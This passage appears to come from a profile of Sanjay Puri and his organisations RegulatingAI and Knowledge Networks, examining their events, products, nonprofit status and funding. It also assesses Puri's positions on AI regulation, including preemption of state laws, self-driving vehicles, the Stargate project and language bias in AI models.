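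The copy comes from the Associated Press website, which ran the announcement as paid content and noted that AP's journalists had no part in it. A local Fox station's website carried another release in the same way. Knowledge Networks (2025) issued that release in November to describe its part in the UN's World Summit for Social Development in Qatar, where participants discussed trust in the AI systems governments use for welfare and public administration. In its Shorty Awards entry, RegulatingAI says that AP News, NBC, CBS, Fox and ABC have "featured" it. Some of that coverage may also have been press releases rather than reporting.

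Puri hosted another session with Club de Madrid in 2026, before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. The panel included Aho, the former Finnish president Tarja Halonen, the former Nigerian education minister Obiageli Ezekwesili and Micky Tripathi, who oversees AI at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. They discussed who should be responsible when an AI system causes harm and how poorer countries could benefit from the technology. Halonen favoured rules for each sector, drawn up with industry and civil society. Ezekwesili suggested a minimum set of global principles that each country could build on in its own way.

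The main account of the session is RegulatingAI's *RegualtingAI's Sanjay Puri and Club de Madrid Lead Global Call* (2026), which Club de Madrid also keeps on its site. The account misspells RegulatingAI in its title and gives the main speaker, an ITU official, two different names. The organisers planned to send their conclusions to the UN's leadership. Even if the UN received them, that would not show that they affected the July meeting.

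A day later, RegulatingAI (2026) publicised an episode on AI and health care with Francisco Sagasti, a former president of Peru, and the physician Ashish Jha. Knowledge Networks goes further on its recruitment page, saying the partnership involves "training former world leaders" in AI governance. The events described above were panels and interviews with the former leaders as speakers.

### Knowledge Networks and PolicyOra

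Knowledge Networks has since expanded from public discussion into services for companies. In 2026 it launched PolicyOra, an online service that tracks AI laws and policies. According to the launch announcement, which CIO Influence reprinted as *Knowledge Networks Launches PolicyOra.ai, a Dedicated Intelligence Platform for AI Policy*, the service combines new laws, regulatory filings and expert analysis in a single feed for compliance teams, researchers and executives.

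PolicyOra was running by 22 April 2026, when Knowledge Networks published *PolicyOra Data Reveals Rising Compliance Pressure on Enterprise Legal Teams* (2026). Civic Tech Field Guide, an outside directory of civic technology, lists PolicyOra as active in its entry *PolicyOra.ai*, but the entry links to the launch press release.

According to the recruitment page, PolicyOra covers more than 50 jurisdictions. Users can ask questions in ordinary language, compare countries' rules and receive alerts when rules change. The page also claims that PolicyOra serves Fortune 500 companies, law firms and government agencies, but names none of them. It lists a percentage for each major set of rules, such as 95% for the EU's AI Act and 60% for the United Arab Emirates' strategy, without explaining what the percentages measure. The list also includes Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill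 that had lapsed in January 2025.

Knowledge Networks has also planned a certificate in responsible AI for senior executives. Its page *The World's Premier Responsible AI Leadership Certification* describes a course on risk management, ethics, strategy, legal compliance and assessing the effects of AI. Knowledge Networks called the certificate the world's premier one before launching it, with the launch planned for the second quarter of 2026.

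Like the PolicyOra page, it is an invitation to join an advisory board. Members of either board would serve for a year, attend four online meetings of one or two hours, help with strategy, make introductions and promote the product in public. In return, they would get free use of the product.

The other programmes in the launch announcement include CAIO Connect, a network for chief AI officers, and the AI Speakers Bureau, which supplies experts to governments, company boards and conferences. They also include a fellowship, awards and a video project called Moonshots.TV.

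### Legal status and funding

In 2024 Puri described RegulatingAI as a 501(c)(3). By September 2025 it was calling itself "an initiative of Knowledge Networks", which the certification page lists as a 501(c)(3) in Virginia. The PolicyOra page calls Knowledge Networks an "event curation and global convening organization" and does not mention that it is a nonprofit.

A web link in the September 2025 announcement contains the name "Regulating AI Inc", which suggests that RegulatingAI was once a separate corporation. It may have become a programme of Knowledge Networks, changed its name to Knowledge Networks, or remained a separate legal body under the same leadership. Puri has used the titles president of RegulatingAI and founder, chief executive and chairman of Knowledge Networks.

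The tax status of both organisations therefore rests on their own statements, which have not been checked against tax filings or state registration. Most 501(c)(3) organisations other than churches must file a yearly return, which the public can read. Larger groups' returns show income, spending and the pay of senior officers. Groups with receipts of $50,000 or less usually need to send only a short electronic notice.

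It is also unclear who pays for the work, because none of the announcements names a donor or gives a budget. The certification page includes a revenue forecast for the fifth year, so Knowledge Networks evidently expects to earn money from customers. A charity may do this, but it can owe tax on income from a business unrelated to its charitable purpose.

### Briefings without campaign money

Like USINPAC, RegulatingAI has briefed congressional staff and brought politicians from both parties to its events. As a 501(c)(3), it cannot give candidates money, as USINPAC could, but it can offer politicians an interview, a place on a panel or a seat on an advisory board.

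RegulatingAI also differs from USINPAC in its position on lobbying. USINPAC asked members of Congress to vote for particular measures, such as the nuclear agreement. Puri said of RegulatingAI, "We're not lobbying", and described its work as educating decision-makers. At the 2024 briefing, RegulatingAI urged Congress to deal with AI regulation in general, which fits that description, whereas asking the staff to support a named bill would have been lobbying.

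Puri has nonetheless set political goals for RegulatingAI. He told The American Bazaar that it would be "a win" to get deepfakes, discrimination and bias in hiring onto the legislative agenda. It is hard to tell whether the briefings have helped, because many other groups were pressing Congress on the same subjects.

USINPAC is easier to examine from outside because of its federal filings. A charity generally does not have to make its donors' names public.

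## What Puri argues about regulating AI

Puri wants governments to regulate AI and thinks they can do it without slowing the technology down. He seems to have written little about this. His media kit lists only one media appearance on technology, a piece in International Policy Digest called *Technology is a useful servant but a dangerous master*. He explains his views most fully in a 2024 interview with The American Bazaar, and press releases add short quotations from 2024 to 2026.

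Puri bases his case for regulation on the large changes he expects from AI. He told The American Bazaar that AI was "a true transformation", unlike the excitement over the metaverse or cryptocurrency, and that in his lifetime it would bring health care to everyone and a personal tutor to every child. He also saw some risk of "irrational exuberance" among investors. At the Club de Madrid session in May 2026, he said people had to choose between "governed innovation and ungoverned risk", according to RegulatingAI. The slogan doesn't account for rules that make products slower or more expensive to build, which Puri himself worries about when he discusses small companies.

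### Drugs and aircraft

Puri compares AI safeguards to the testing of cancer drugs and aircraft. In the United States, a company must run clinical trials and get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an airliner's design before it carries passengers. The comparison could easily be taken as a call for the government to approve AI models before their release.

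Puri wanted "a consistent set of rules that AI developers can follow", and said the aim was "not to stop innovation". Such rules could require companies to publish their safety practices or pay for the harm they cause, without making anyone apply for a licence.

His later statements leave the question open. In Qatar in November 2025, according to Knowledge Networks, he named "risk-based regulation" as one of five foundations of AI governance, along with localised AI strategies, strong data governance, public participation and international cooperation. Risk-based rules are stricter for more dangerous uses. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans a few uses and requires checks before sale on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Puri may favour something similar, but he has not said which uses would need checking in advance. Sean Cleary, an adviser to Club de Madrid, called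 for oversight before deployment at the May 2026 session, but he was speaking for himself.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has taken the same comparison much further. According to Open Magazine's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*, Amodei wrote that frontier models, the most capable ones, should be tested and audited like airplanes. If a model fell short of high safety standards, its release "should be blocked or reversed". Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up only a voluntary review. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026), a statement from a group that opposes heavy regulation, contrasts the order with the FDA's approval system.

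Approval would also be harder to apply to AI than to drugs. A clinical trial tests a drug against a particular disease, while people use a general-purpose model for many tasks and its developer may update it every few weeks. Trials are expensive too, so an equivalent for AI would favour the large companies that Puri does not want to dominate the market. His comparison is most useful as a reminder that people already accept safety rules for useful but dangerous products, though it offers little guidance on what the rules for AI should be.

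Some of Puri's guests have discussed catastrophic risks from AI. Soumoshree Mukherjee reported in The American Bazaar that California state senator Scott Wiener warned on the podcast of attacks on the power grid and of biological and chemical weapons. Biological threats also came up in Puri's June 2026 episode with Francisco Sagasti and Ashish Jha. No statement by Puri himself on catastrophic risk, loss of control over AI or a slowdown of frontier AI has turned up.

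### One set of rules

Puri told The American Bazaar that he hoped to help create a global framework, because a "fragmented regulatory landscape" would stifle innovation. He has kept an international focus since. EIN Presswire's *World Leaders Call for Urgent Action on Democratic AI Governance at UNGA80* (2025), a press release about the September roundtable in New York, quotes him as saying that governance "must not fall behind" the technology. At the roundtable, RegulatingAI and Club de Madrid also promised to support new UN mechanisms.

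The May 2026 session produced a more specific list. EIN Presswire's *Regulating AI and Club de Madrid Co-Host Global Webinar* (2026) gives six joint priorities, including talks on autonomous weapons, trial projects in areas such as health care and elections, and a "Minimum Global Baseline" based on human rights, transparency and non-discrimination.

A baseline would achieve only part of what Puri asked for in 2024. Every participating country would have to meet it, but each could add stricter rules, so a company selling in 20 countries might still face 20 different sets of rules. His call for "localised" strategies also implies some variation, but he has not explained how much he would accept.

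Within the United States, the variation comes from the states. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. Those numbers overstate the conflict because the bills deal with subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making systems and rogue AI, and one state's law on deepfakes does not contradict another's on hiring software.

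Writers in the newsletter AI Frontiers knew of no clear case in which a company could not obey two states' AI laws at once, but they accepted that following different laws costs money, especially for smaller firms. The *AIN Executive Order Statement* from the American Innovators Network, a group that speaks for startups, goes further and calls the patchwork of state laws "an existential threat to Little Tech". Puri's claim about the cost is well supported, but it is less clear that different rules would stifle innovation, since companies can still operate across state lines.

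Congress could make AI rules uniform through preemption, passing a federal law that overrides state laws. Wiener said on the podcast that one national set of rules would be ideal, but feared that Congress would replace strong state laws with a weak or unenforced one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged universal preemption "likely unnecessary for now" and suggested that Congress start with national security. Puri's view of preemption is unknown. He could want consistent rules without supporting preemption, since states can also make their rules consistent by copying one another's laws.

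### Self-driving vehicles

Puri is most specific about uniform rules when he talks about transport. He told The American Bazaar that the difficulty was the "regulatory patchwork" between states and countries, not the technology. He thought consistent rules mattered most for commercial vehicles, since a truck may cross several states on one journey. He also expected self-driving trucks to help with a shortage of drivers.

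Puri gave two safety reasons for regulation: self-driving vehicles must still obey traffic rules, and the law must make clear who is accountable after an accident. When no one is driving, the accountable party could be the manufacturer, the software company or the fleet owner. Puri did not say which he would hold accountable.

Puri was too quick to dismiss the idea that the technology was a problem. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. The case also counts in favour of state regulation, because a state agency acted within weeks.

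Puri had a professional interest in the subject, because the transport startups that Autonebula supported could expand more easily under uniform rules. The interview introduced him as Autonebula's founder, so readers could take the connection into account.

### The forecast about Congress

In the same interview, Puri said "we're unlikely to see a comprehensive AI bill" from Congress, and he expected "incremental regulations" on specific subjects such as deepfakes. He blamed political polarisation and pointed out that Congress had passed none of the more than 100 AI-related bills.

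Puri was right to expect a narrow law on deepfakes. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law does not cover, for example, a fabricated speech by a politician. Wiener overlooked the law when he said on the podcast some months later that the United States had no deepfake regulations.

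Puri has also been right so far about a comprehensive law. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* reports that Congress had not enacted one by early 2026. Little had changed by 2 December, when Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, criticised the federal government for relying on "workarounds, shortcuts, patches, and quick fixes". They want Congress to create a new expert agency.

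The forecast was fairly safe because senators were already planning to legislate on AI one subject at a time. In May 2024, the Senate's bipartisan working group on AI had published a roadmap that left legislation to individual committees.

Puri did not predict how hard Washington would try to stop states from regulating AI. In June 2025, according to the Cato Institute, Republicans in Congress tried to ban state AI laws for ten years, but the ban failed in the Senate. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes a second failed attempt, through the annual defence bill.

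Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days and refer some of them to a new Justice Department task force. According to *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026), a May review by the law firm K&L Gates, the task force had existed since January but the Commerce Department's evaluation had stalled.

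### Large companies and small ones

Puri fears that a few companies will control AI, as he thinks they control social media, and that regulation could help them do it. He told The American Bazaar that large technology companies have asked for rules, and that some smaller ones suspect the purpose is to keep them out. A company with a large legal department can absorb compliance costs that would ruin a startup. On a panel at the Financial Times's AI summit in London in November 2024, he and the law professor Angela Zhang discussed technology monopolies, privacy and access to AI for all businesses, according to RegulatingAI (2024).

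Lawmakers can deal with compliance costs by exempting smaller firms. California's SB 53, for example, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Puri asked for rules "crafted carefully" to protect smaller players, but did not propose a threshold or an exemption.

Exemptions would do little to reduce the market power that large companies already have. Ramzanali and Lenhart blame that power on too little regulation. AI developers depend on cloud computing and data, and they reach users through search engines, browsers and app stores. Large technology companies run those markets, and Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the government never dealt with the problems in them. If they are right, a startup exempt from every AI rule could still have to rent its computers from a competitor. Puri said in the interview that he wanted a "diverse and competitive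 AI ecosystem", but did not discuss competition law.

Puri's media kit says he also advocates a chief AI officer among a company's top executives, with responsibility for both innovation and ethical standards. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *AI governance, copyright, global collaboration* that guests on his podcast predicted the role would soon become standard at major corporations. Puri has an interest here too, since Knowledge Networks runs a network for chief AI officers and he hosts a podcast about them.

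### Praise for Stargate

On 21 January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and others to build AI data centres. The companies intended to invest $100 billion at first and up to $500 billion over four years. Four days later, RegulatingAI (2025) praised the project. Puri called it "a pivotal moment for U.S. leadership in AI technology".

He also wanted "robust ethical standards" to guide the work and startups to have access to the computing power so that they could compete "on a more level playing field". He did not make his support conditional on either, or say what the standards should be, who should enforce them or how much computing power Stargate should set aside for small firms. The project also gave control of an enormous investment to the kind of companies whose dominance he feared. The published statement breaks off mid-sentence after the words "We hope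 that Stargate", so RegulatingAI may have meant to ask for more.

The timing is also awkward, because Trump had revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI the day before he announced Stargate. Puri had listed that order in his interview among existing American safeguards, but RegulatingAI's statement did not mention the revocation. One press release is thin evidence of an organisation's priorities, and an organisation that wanted to work with the new administration had reason to be polite, but RegulatingAI did welcome the growth immediately and leave the safeguards for later.

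The statement does not mention electricity either, although Puri had told The American Bazaar that data centres used a great deal of energy, especially for cooling. He suggested very small nuclear reactors as one possible source of power and recommended small language models for tasks that do not need a large one.

### Language and culture

One of Puri's main concerns is that AI developers train their models mostly on English-language material. He told The American Bazaar that the models could favour Western cultures and miss the history and customs of other places. He thought regional languages might disappear, particularly those with little presence online.

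The first part of this is well founded. Models learn from the text their developers give them, and they have tended to perform worse in languages with little written material online. The threat to the languages is harder to assess, because AI can also make it easier to live and work in a minority language. Maya Sherman, a guest on the podcast, described farmers in India learning about multilingual chatbots. *RegulatingAI Podcast with Sanjay Puri*, a press release on the website of the American radio station KBEW 98 Country, presents translation tools as a way to bring more Indians online.

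Puri mentioned that some countries were building their own language models, but he did not propose a law on the subject. Regulators could require companies to test their products in local languages before selling them to a government, but someone would still have to pay people to write, record or digitise the missing text. National models may do little for the languages most at risk, since many of these are spoken by small minorities whose governments work in another language.
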